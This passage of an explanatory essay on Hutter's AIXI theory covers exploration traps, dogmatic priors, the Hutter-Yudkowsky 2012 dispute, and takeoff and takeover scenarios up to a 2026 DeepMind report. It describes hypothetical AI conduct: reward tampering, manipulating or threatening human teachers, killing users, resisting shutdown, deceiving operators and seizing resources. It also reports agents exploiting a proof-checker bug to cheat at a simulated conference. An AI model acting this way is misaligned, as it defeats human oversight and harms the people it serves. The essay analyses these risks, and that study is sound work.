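Several agents fix this by exploring more than they would if they only maximized expected reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

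In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) used a method from 1933. Their agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that environment were real for about one horizon, and then picks again. If the agent expects more reward in that environment than it actually receives, acting on it reveals the error. They proved that the agent's expected shortfall relative to the best possible policy goes to zero over time.

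In the stay-or-deviate example, each time the Thompson sampling agent picks a world, it has a 10% chance of picking the one where deviation is rewarded. The chance that it is still staying put after 22 picks is 0.9^22, or about 10%, and it is certain to deviate eventually. If deviation is rewarded, the agent escapes the bad prior, but that prior gave a 90% chance that deviation leads to hell, which would ruin the agent.

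Strong asymptotic optimality took longer to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent that always takes the same action after the same history can achieve it under any reasonable discount. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that an agent called Inq can do so when the horizon is bounded. Inq explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more.

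*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts the reward that will follow each possible action and usually takes the best one, but takes a random action at a small fixed rate. Kim and Lee proved that the agent eventually performs within any chosen margin of optimal if its hypotheses include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards.

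### Exploration and traps

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent's performance only with the best still possible from its current position. An agent that gets permanently stuck where there is no reward meets the definition from then on, because no agent could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is more than a quirk of the definition.

The first step of their proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has tried some course of action 50 times and would never try it again. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward for ever after the 51st try. The agent can't rule this world out, and would fall short of the optimum there for ever if it never made the 51st try. So it has to make that try, and the same argument applies to the 52nd. The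 proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward for ever, because an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring.

The second step is a probability calculation. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that carries at least a 1% risk of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and in the long run it falls to zero. The agent can avoid this only by losing access to the danger. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and compare it with a patient in a mental hospital where even pens are forbidden because they can be used for self-harm. The result is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only in the weak sense. Either they are destroyed, or opportunities for destruction stop coming up regularly.

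One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. Cohen and colleagues write that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior" in a dangerous world, and they propose another agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

So asymptotic optimality is a poor replacement for the standards that failed. AIXI falls short of it partly because it considers what it could lose by exploring, as we would want an intelligent agent to. But AIXI estimates that loss using its prior, and a bad prior can make harmless actions look fatal.

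### Natural machines and long experience

The obvious defence of AIXI is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. For example, the machine that makes all actions equally good has no program with fewer bits than the agent's lifetime has time steps, so a longer lifetime would require a new machine.

A general definition of "natural" has proved hard to find. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. He hoped that moving at random from machine to machine, with short translations more likely, would settle into a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that someone must still choose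 the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a machine can pass this test and still keep the agent stuck on one policy. With ε = 0.1, simulating the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes about four extra bits, and the program for the reverse direction is short too if the policy is simple.

Long experience is another possible remedy. More of the same experience wouldn't help the agent that stays put, but a record of other agents' actions would. If AIXI's history included a single deviation that earned a reward of 1, AIXI would rule out the world where every deviation leads to hell. But no record could rule out a world where deviation leads to hell only from tomorrow. Such a world has little weight on an ordinary machine, because specifying the date and the change of rule takes extra bits, but its weight could be large on a machine built to favour it. Experience can therefore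 correct a moderately bad prior, but not every prior that the mathematics allows.

### What "most intelligent" still means

Given a reference machine and a horizon, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under that machine's prior. AIXI is therefore optimal relative to its own beliefs, but the theory doesn't guarantee that those beliefs suit the world it is in.

Kim and Lee still describe AIXI as a useful model of powerful goal-driven AI, and arguments about risk that use the theory depend on that being true. Such arguments often predict that AIXI would take some drastic step because that step leads to the most reward. This prediction holds only if AIXI gives enough probability to worlds where the step works, compared with worlds where it ends in disaster. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of doing nothing would do nothing, as long as that kept bringing reward. The prediction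 therefore requires a reasonably natural prior and a history that has taught the agent enough about its surroundings, neither of which is part of AIXI's definition.

These assumptions are modest for a machine that people would want to build. Developers would discard an agent that did nothing or predicted worse than chance, and an agent that earns high reward across many tasks evidently doesn't have a prior that stops it from doing so. The bad priors are a good reason to reject a proof that every AIXI is dangerous, but they give little reason to expect a capable reward-seeker to be harmless.

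Cohen and colleagues' theorem about traps covers any event that could appear in the agent's history, not only the agent's own destruction. An agent that explored enough to be asymptotically optimal would therefore also cause accidents to the people around it, unless it lost the ability to do so. Its repeated experiments would be enough to cause them, even if it had no hostile aim.

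## The risk-focused reading: AIXI as an agent that would harm its users

Risk-focused researchers accept that AIXI would be extremely capable and worry about what it would do. Yudkowsky (2015) calls it an "(evil) superintelligent AI" that anyone with unlimited computing power could write in a page of Python code. He expects it could solve, roughly speaking, every ordinary problem that a person or an "intergalactic civilization" could. The argument that AIXI would harm its users depends on the sum of rewards in the square brackets of Hutter's equation and doesn't require AIXI to have any ill will.

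### A goal made of inputs

Each reward in that sum is only an input to the agent. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give a household robot a reward of 1 at each step when the kitchen is clean. In one possible future, the robot keeps the kitchen clean for 100 steps and the trainer presses the button each time. In another, the robot locks the trainer out and tapes the button down for 100 steps. The rewards sum to 100 in both cases. The equation has no term for the kitchen or the trainer, so the robot has no reason to prefer the first future.

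Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out in *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), the day after Hutter announced his theory on a mailing list, that Hutter's model puts the agent's real objectives in the part of the environment that gives out rewards. Unless that part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit its evaluator's weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. Assuming a clever enough evaluator would only move the problem. Dai wanted to put the evaluation inside the agent and let its goals refer to the state of the world. People have goals like this, since they care about what happens after they die. He expected the mathematics to be very difficult, because there was little theory about what goes on inside arbitrary programs.

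In 2012 Yudkowsky explained why it is hard to give AIXI a goal about the world outside its inputs. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that need to share only the form of their inputs and outputs. One might model the world as atoms and another as quantum fields, so a designer who wants a clean kitchen would need a way to find the kitchen in every program. It is easy to change the equation so that AIXI maximises some other function of its inputs, such as the amount of blue in its camera image, but nobody knew how to make it maximise something outside them. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. The task, which he said was also unsolved, is to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that makes gliders (small moving patterns) without telling it in advance what its world consists of.

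*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, takes up the same problem and scores the world-programs themselves instead of the inputs they produce. Hutter's choice of goal, not unlimited computing power, is therefore what makes AIXI care only about its inputs.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discusses reward in a chapter on the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes this as the problem of how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. Bostrom argues that an agent trained by reward keeps the same final goal, which is to maximise future reward. As it learns, it only gets better at estimating which situations lead to reward.

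Bostrom's formula for an ideal reward-learner has the same form as Hutter's but leaves open which probabilities the agent uses. People can keep a weak agent away from its reward channel and make sure that it earns reward only by behaving well. A strong agent has an incentive to end this dependence on human wishes, so Bostrom calls our relationship with such a machine "fundamentally antagonistic". He doesn't think moving the source of approval inside the machine helps. In designs where one module chooses the actions and another criticises them, a resourceful enough first module could alter or remove the second.

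Bostrom says reward tampering is likely, but only for an agent that understands the world well enough to think of it. He also allows that a safe machine might use reward learning, as long as something other than reward maximisation governs the machine as a whole.

*Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's argument that a very intelligent machine could realise what its makers had meant and still not do it. In the example, someone asks an AI to make people smile, and it does so by manipulating their facial muscles. The AI knows that this isn't what the person meant, but that knowledge doesn't change its goal, which is to produce smiles.

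### Why study a machine that nobody can build

*Unbounded analysis*, an essay on a method that MIRI has used, defends reasoning about impossible machines with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess opponent can reply in many ways. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the exhaustive search for perfect play to which Hutter compares AIXI. Unlike Poe, Shannon knew what to compute, but he lacked a fast enough way to do it, and another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

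According to the essay, AI safety is still in Poe's position, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer. AIXI helps separate this problem from the lack of computing power, since its definition assumes unlimited computing power and we still don't know what to ask for. Yudkowsky compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in physics lessons, an unrealistic example that students have to understand before moving on to anything more complicated.

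Because AIXI is completely defined, objections to it are also harder to escape. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that recognise and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky told him in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that he had criticised this proposal in particular because Hibbard had published it, though other researchers had made similar mistakes. By Yudkowsky's account, when he argued that reinforcement alone would not make an AI safe, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked a temporal credit assignment algorithm, which works out which earlier action earned a later reward. Nobody can answer an objection to AIXI by adding a missing part in this way. *Unbounded analysis* calls Hutter's proposal a "watershed moment" partly because nobody could answer a criticism of it with "Oh, I didn't mean that".

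In 2003 Yudkowsky tried to use AIXI to test Ben Goertzel's plans for Novamente, an AI system Goertzel was developing. Goertzel expected to learn how to make Novamente moral largely by working with it. Yudkowsky replied that a completely selfish AI could appear to do well under such training, because behaving well would be in its own interest until it no longer needed its trainer. He offered to show that Goertzel's approach would end in disaster if applied to AIXI, and said that anyone who couldn't see the danger there wasn't ready to build a safe Novamente. Goertzel answered that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI, and that his team would understand Novamente far better, so people shouldn't infer much about what they would notice in it from what he had noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments.

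Goertzel had a point, because a flaw in AIXI applies to another design only if that design shares the feature that causes the flaw. Yudkowsky accepted in 2012 that other systems need not work like AIXI. He concluded that "you need to look a lot harder at an equation" before deciding that it does what you want.

The essay also describes ways the method can fail. Since nobody can run the program, some mistakes that a test would have caught go unnoticed. Researchers can also simplify away the part of the problem they didn't understand. Someone studying how a machine could safely design its successor might assume that the machine can simulate the successor exactly. This removes the original problem, which was how the machine could trust a successor it can't fully predict. Or a researcher might add a term to AIXI's equation for "effects on the agent's own hardware" without saying how to calculate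 it. AIXI's definition has no such term because it places the agent outside its world.

A reader commenting on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* found the comparison with Poe and Shannon "a bit fishy", because Solomonoff induction assumes infinite computing power and not just an absurdly large amount. This is a fair objection to treating AIXI as a plan that engineers could gradually make practical. It is a weaker objection to the argument about goals, because AIXItl needs only finite computing power and its programs still aim to maximise the same sum of rewards.

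### The 2012 dispute

In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that this argument had convinced Hutter. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting "tool" AI. Karnofsky meant software like Google Maps, which shows people a plan and lets them decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky answered that if anyone stated such a proposal precisely enough, he could show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He complained that the designers usually said they had meant something else. He described Hutter as a rare exception who had realised, after some discussion with the institute's staff, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

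This surprised a reader who knew Hutter slightly. The reader first asked Carl Shulman, who had contributed to Yudkowsky's reply and had written elsewhere that a similar argument had convinced "the AIXI originators". Shulman remembered overhearing part of a conversation between Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber, not Hutter, a few years earlier at a Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. He recalled that Schmidhuber had resisted Yudkowsky's argument and later agreed with it. The reader then asked Hutter, who answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Hutter added that he had no time for blog discussions and recommended his recent article on AIXI and the technological singularity.

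Yudkowsky told the reader to publish all this. He stood by his recollection and said he had noticed that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things and require reconvincing". He wrote that people also tend to believe they have always held their present opinions, which might explain the denial. He acknowledged that he might have misremembered and then given Shulman a false memory too. The reader pointed out that this last possibility didn't apply, because Shulman's memory was of Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky suggested that he and Hutter start again, with no blame on either side, and record a public conversation.

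As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hutter had responded to the concern by inventing a version of AIXI with an extremely steep discount on future rewards, which Yudkowsky called the Azathoth Equation. The agent would stay in its box pressing its own button as long as it didn't expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds. With one step per second and a discount factor of 0.1, for example, all the rewards from five seconds onwards would together count for only 1/100,000 of the total. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised if Hutter didn't remember proposing it. Hutter had already sent his answer by then, so his answer doesn't address this.

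The exchange shows that in 2012 Hutter rejected the statement and thought the questions were mostly unsettled, but not what he had said years earlier. Nobody produced a recording or notes, and the only other witness remembered a different person. Even if Hutter did propose the Azathoth Equation, he could have done so because he took the concern seriously, without believing that AIXI would kill anyone. Other memories of these arguments were unreliable too. One forum member recalled a talk in which AIXI "gets rid of all the humans" and puts a brick on its reward button, and at first attributed it to Yudkowsky, although someone else had given it.

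Hutter's published work is better evidence of his views. By 2003 he had written that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He considered this a problem with any successful AI, not just AIXI. His book on the theory also says that if there are no people to manipulate, AIXI may hack into its own reward feedback, though it would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs. Hutter had acknowledged part of what Yudkowsky attributed to him, but not that AIXI would kill its users.

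Hutter later moved closer to Bostrom's position. Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that Bostrom "convincingly argues" for the importance of giving superintelligent agents robust goals. They also wrote that generally intelligent agents that learn from reward have an incentive to take control of the reward sensor instead of doing the intended task. They still called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for controlling such agents.

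Whether Hutter ever agreed with Yudkowsky doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Shulman himself wrote in another discussion that no one had "offered a proof" of what AIXI would do if it were part of the real world.

### From a known goal to an unknown one

The older argument applies to machines whose goal is reward, but a machine trained with reward may end up with some other goal. A programmer arguing with MIRI's supporters online gave the example of a robot arm whose trainers reward it for writing prime numbers on a blackboard. Training gives the robot a model that predicts reward, and at first the model only checks whether the number on the board is prime. The robot uses this model to choose its actions, so pressing the reward button without writing a prime has no value for it. Another commenter objected that if the robot kept learning and happened to hit the button, it would learn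 to press it again.

The programmer found the example reassuring, but the robot's trainers would need to know what goal it had actually acquired. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related problem. It treats AIXI as a good model of an agent outside its world and contrasts it with an agent that is part of its world. An agent of the second kind might, while searching for solutions, create optimisers inside itself whose goals conflict with its own. Training a neural network is also a search, and it too might produce an optimiser with its own goals.

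MIRI now puts this uncertainty about goals at the centre of its case. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) first argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, citing AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person. It then argues that artificial superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would be lethally dangerous. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

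In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect AIs to end up with the wrong goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour scores well, but they don't write its goals into it and can't read its goals from those numbers. Different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners, which would have been hard to predict from the selection criterion alone.

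AIXI's designers know exactly what its goal is, and the danger is that it will pursue that goal. In the newer argument, the danger is that training gives a machine a goal its designers don't know and didn't want. This argument can apply to machines that don't resemble AIXI and don't care about reward. It is harder to check, though, because no formula predicts which goals training will produce, whereas Hutter's equation specifies what AIXI maximises. The claim that those goals will very likely be wrong therefore depends on analogies and on evidence from trained systems. Studying AIXI can't settle it, because learning never changes AIXI's goal.

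In both versions, being intelligent doesn't give an agent the right goals. AIXI would plan equally well whether its rewards came from curing diseases or from spreading them. Yudkowsky says AIXI illustrates this independence of goals from intelligence, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. The newer version also keeps the older one's reason for expecting conflict with people, which is that an agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It applies whether the agent is protecting its future rewards or some goal that its makers never intended.

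The prediction that the machine will seize its reward button now applies only to machines that come to pursue reward itself. If AIXI Labs is right about agents that keep learning from reward, the older argument would still matter for those agents.

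## Hutter's view: superintelligence as a mathematical subject with open questions

Hutter's early remarks on danger come from a discussion of robots that can break down, on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains almost the same words. Hutter observes that a robot rewarded for its work has a reason to keep itself in good order, since a faulty robot works badly and earns less. But it might run perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, before it has had a chance to learn that it should recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in survival skills, as animals have reflexes.

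His warning about agents that manipulate or threaten their teachers follows directly. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, cites these pages and describes a cruder case, in which an agent that is rewarded for helping a person performs brain surgery on that person so that the reward comes whether it helps or not.

Hutter expected AIXI to avoid tampering with its own reward because, like taking hard drugs, this was unlikely to help it survive. Suppose a robot can earn 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps by honest work, a total of 500. If it hacks its reward to get 1 per step but neglects its battery and stops after 100 steps, it earns only 100. If it hacks its reward and keeps its battery charged for all 1,000 steps, it earns 1,000. Hutter's argument therefore gives AIXI a reason to avoid self-destructive tampering, but not tampering that leaves it in working order.

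### A list of questions

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter imagined giving an AIXI brain to ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, and releasing it into society. Part of its reward would depend on its condition, such as its battery level, and part would come from a teacher. He wrote that some questions about such a robot need rigorous investigation before anyone risks the experiment.

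He briefly answered several of these questions there and in a second article from the same month. He wrote that AIXI would listen to a teacher, but would probably also manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. It would probably improve itself, and copy itself if it believed that copies would serve its goals. It would kill itself if its upbringing had convinced it that death leads to maximal reward forever, and avoid death if it expected the opposite. He left open whether pure reward maximisers are "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or would be friendly because friendliness brings them more reward. He told Yudkowsky's reader that year that these were mainly open questions, repeating what he had just published.

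Hutter expects mathematics to answer many of these questions, because AIXI is completely defined. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he wrote that most open questions about the theory can be treated rigorously, even those that sound vague or philosophical. In 2012 he thought it might even be possible to settle whether an AIXI would be benign or would kill or enslave people.

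Hutter's 2015 proof with Leike makes a single answer to how AIXI would treat people unlikely, since a dogmatic prior could make it follow a friendly policy or a murderous one. A theorem about this therefore has to state which prior and history it assumes. Hutter's answer on suicide likewise depends on what the agent has come to believe.

### Speed and intelligence

The second article, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), extends the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the technological singularity, a hypothetical scenario in which progress speeds itself up until it becomes infinite in a finite time. Hutter repeats an argument that goes back to Solomonoff and that Yudkowsky summarized in 1996. In this argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then work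 twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Hutter expects physics to prevent that, but thinks that converting the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation.

This argument is about speed, and Hutter doubts that greater speed must bring greater intelligence. Suppose a computer runs a simulated society and everything inside doubles in speed. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. If only one agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations and should decide better, though it gets less new information per hour of its own thinking. If only its surroundings speed up, it has more information for each decision but less time to reason about it. Hutter suspects that both kinds of improvement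 eventually stop. He also points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He concludes that a singularity would certainly bring an explosion of speed, but not necessarily one of intelligence.

Even a mind no more intelligent than a person's would be hard for people to supervise if it ran a thousand times faster, because it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

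Hutter's other doubt comes from the Legg-Hutter score. AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence on this measure has an upper limit and, at face value, cannot explode. In noughts and crosses, even the fastest computer cannot improve on perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but players can only get closer to it. One could rescale the score to remove the limit. If I is an agent's score as a fraction of the maximum, 1/(1 − I) is 1,000 at 0.999 and 10,000 at 0.9999. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since an agent at 0.9999 may be only slightly better than one at 0.999.

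Hutter saw that a slight advantage could still be decisive, as when someone wins a race by a fraction of a second and takes everything. He didn't know where people stand on the scale. He doubted that they were near the top but couldn't rule it out. If they were, machines would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so. Knowing that a limit exists therefore helps little in judging the danger unless we also know how far below it people are, and we can't use the score to find out because nobody can compute it.

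### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter calls the software minds in his scenario insiders and ordinary people outsiders. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers. Outsiders could at first record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter argues from information theory that a very intelligent society might look like random noise from outside, because a society that handles a great deal of information has good reason to compress it, and perfectly compressed data looks random. People who tried to keep up by connecting their brains to computers would gradually become insiders as the artificial part took over the thinking.

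In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers. Outsiders must then compete for resources with more intelligent beings, and Hutter thinks they would probably have to flee. In theory only the speed of light limits the expansion, so it would soon overtake them, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". An inward explosion ends when the computers are as efficient as physics allows, and an outward explosion ends when no usable matter is left. Hutter thought technology was already growing in both directions, with computers becoming faster and more numerous.

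The economist Robin Hanson liked Hutter's article but thought the past suggested a gentler outcome. In *Hutter on Singularity*, he pointed out that foragers found farming societies harder to understand the faster those societies changed, and farmers found the same with industrial cities, but understanding never suddenly became impossible. Farmers did quickly displace foragers from good land. Industry needed much less land, and farming has continued beside it through many doublings of the industrial economy. Hanson saw no reason to expect quick displacement if the new economy doesn't mainly need land.

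His argument depends on that condition, and a commenter replied that machines would want the Earth's surface for electricity and cooling. He also measures time in doublings of the new economy. Hutter takes figures from Hanson's earlier work, in which the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years and an economy run by superhuman machines might double every month. Twenty doublings take 300 years at the first rate and 20 months at the second, so old ways of life could survive for many doublings and still disappear within a few years.

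### A society of competing agents

Hutter assumes that the insiders would be many separate agents that sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. He wrote that people could try out different goals for the first machines, "but ultimately we will lose control", because the machines would build others. Agents that want more computing power would get more of it and spread, while the rest died out. For example, if the 1% of a population that wants more computing power multiplies 10% faster per generation than the rest, it becomes a majority after 49 generations and exceeds 99% after 100.

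Hutter expected neither heaven nor hell for the agents themselves. They would limit their hostility only where that suited them. He compared this to the way trade has largely replaced war, since modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. This incentive for peace depends on agents being able to hurt each other or having something to trade. The outsiders in his outward explosion can't hurt the agents and have nothing to offer them, so it gives them little protection.

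Hutter predicted that life would also lose much of its value once anyone could copy a mind as easily as a file. People might take part in a dangerous game knowing that yesterday's backup could replace them. Governments might never ban experiments on artificial minds, because copies would be so plentiful. He expected governments to stop paying his salary when a digital version of him could do the same research for almost nothing. In his 2026 book, *Job-Less Utopia: Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI*, he argues that prosperity without human labour is possible and that new jobs will stop replacing the ones that machines take over.

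The competition might end in a society of agents that come as close to AIXI as their computing power allows, so Hutter thinks people could learn something about a singularity by studying his questions about AIXI. He did not say whether he would welcome one, writing that what is desirable is subjective and asking whether anyone can beat evolutionary forces at all. He thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was a lack of interest in building such machines, though he did not consider this very likely. In his view, stopping the research would be politically very difficult but not impossible, and the point of no return might already have passed.

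### Safety claims as theorems

In a 2024 keynote on the safety of superintelligence, Hutter set aside the economic and political risks of AI and spoke only about the agent. He said that if someone can't put a scientific or engineering claim into equations, there may be something wrong with the claim. He presented AIXI as the first model of superintelligence that researchers can study rigorously, and possibly still the only one. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, takes the same approach in its chapter on safety.

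The case for working this way is that "future AI" is too vague to analyse. With a theorem, the agent and the assumptions about the world are explicit, and there is a proof of what the agent will do, so a critic can look for a false assumption or a faulty step. Hutter stressed that small errors in this field can have catastrophic results. His talk covered agents that leave risky decisions to a mentor, agents with only short-term goals, and agents that prefer to stop running once they become too capable. He also now counted reward tampering as a way an agent can fail, and conjectured that an agent that had taken over its reward signal would go on protecting itself.

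Yudkowsky values AIXI's precision for the same reason, but he used the equation mainly to show that a plausible goal can be disastrous. Hutter changes the equation and tries to prove that the new agent behaves better. Such a proof protects people only if the machine they build satisfies the proof's assumptions, which the proof itself can't establish.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

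Hutter's most recent work on the growth of AI is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and revised in November. Legg, Orseau and Wyeth are also among its 14 authors. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

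They place both on a continuum of intelligence that ends with AIXI. They base this continuum on the Legg-Hutter score but don't try to calculate the score for real systems. The theory lets them study superintelligence by starting from this upper limit, as well as by extrapolating from current AI. It supports the idea that intelligence doesn't naturally stop at the human level, but it gives no dates. They admit that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that its arguments for extending current methods to superintelligence are incomplete and inconclusive.

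They base their estimates of speed on recent trends instead. Each year, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on computing hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same work to about a third. Together, these multiply the useful computation available by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they estimate that a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

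They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time. Developers could scale up current systems with more computation and data, or they could find a fundamentally new method. Large numbers of human-level systems could form companies or markets more intelligent than any member. Finally, AI could improve itself by speeding up AI research. Besides rewriting their own code, AIs can produce better training data, and groups of them can become more efficient by specialising. The third route resembles the society Hutter described in 2012, and they cite his insiders as one form that a world of digital minds could take.

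Seven things might slow progress down, and the report pairs each with something that could overcome it.

| Possible obstacle | What could overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data from simulations and from the AI's own work |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI and more efficient technology |
| Today's neural networks can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
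| Research gets harder as the field matures | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from experiments, or large groups of AIs |
| Nobody can test general ability above the human level | AI that helps to design and run the tests |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

Research gets harder. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if useful computation grows tenfold each year, the same money could pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. They would still have to wait for physical experiments, which extra computation can't speed up.

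The obstacle about concepts is harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues think a modern AI trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity. They also list mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. If the obstacle is real, it evidently doesn't stop AI from answering hard questions that people have already formulated.

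Testing is a problem for safety as well as for progress. In one experiment they describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and started a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

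Genewein and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion "cannot be ruled out". With low confidence, they think AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. Progress would stop exactly at the human level only if several obstacles were insurmountable. They also think superintelligence within one or two decades is hard to dismiss.

They assume, rather than predict, that researchers will solve safety and alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) well enough, so that they can concentrate on the technology. They say this is "by no means a given". They expect companies to cut costs by letting AI act with less human supervision, which raises the risk that it pursues power or resources in unintended ways. They are more optimistic about the problem of machines resisting shutdown, which they call "a technical problem with known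 theoretical solutions", though they add that nobody has turned these into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems. One of the solutions they cite is from a 2015 paper by Soares and co-authors, which left the problem open.

### One system or many

Risk-focused arguments for a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, usually start with a single machine. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes an agent that studies how its own intelligence works and builds a better successor, which does the same, until the process reaches some limit. If this happens quickly enough, the first system to start could become more powerful than everyone else combined. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) uses instrumental convergence to explain why it might use that power against people. By default, a superintelligent agent would have reasons to take resources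 that people use, deceive its operators and resist correction.

Whether one system pulls ahead depends on how long its lead is and how fast systems improve. Suppose two projects grow at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times more capable, and the rival may never catch up. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how fast self-improvement would be. It could keep accelerating or soon fade, and there is no past example to estimate from. Spying, copying and the sale of AI services would shorten a lead.

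In his 2012 article, Hutter considered a world ruled by a single mind or a tightly controlled society and thought it might be more peaceful, but he analyzed only worlds shaped by competition. The article therefore doesn't show that many agents are more likely than one, and his disagreement with the risk-focused researchers about how many there will be is partly a difference in which scenario they chose to study. People aren't safe in his scenario either. The MIRI agenda's reasoning about resources applies to each of many agents as well as to a single one, and in Hutter's outward explosion the agents displace or absorb everyone outside their group.

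The number of agents matters more for what people could do about the danger. If one system takes control, its goals determine the future, so success depends on giving the first superintelligence the right goals. In the society Hutter describes, giving the first machines the right goals may not be enough, because competition favours those that put resources ahead of everything else. A risk-focused researcher could reply that agents able to design their successors would protect their goals from this kind of drift. They could do so only if they remained competitive, and a machine that used part of its computing power for human welfare would have less left for competing with machines that didn't.

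## What Legg, Schmidhuber and Hutter's former students think of the danger

Hutter has left most questions about the danger of AI open. Other developers of the theory have answered them, but they disagree. Legg has called AI the greatest risk of this century. Schmidhuber, who led the group in which Hutter devised AIXI, thinks fears about AI are misplaced.

### Shane Legg

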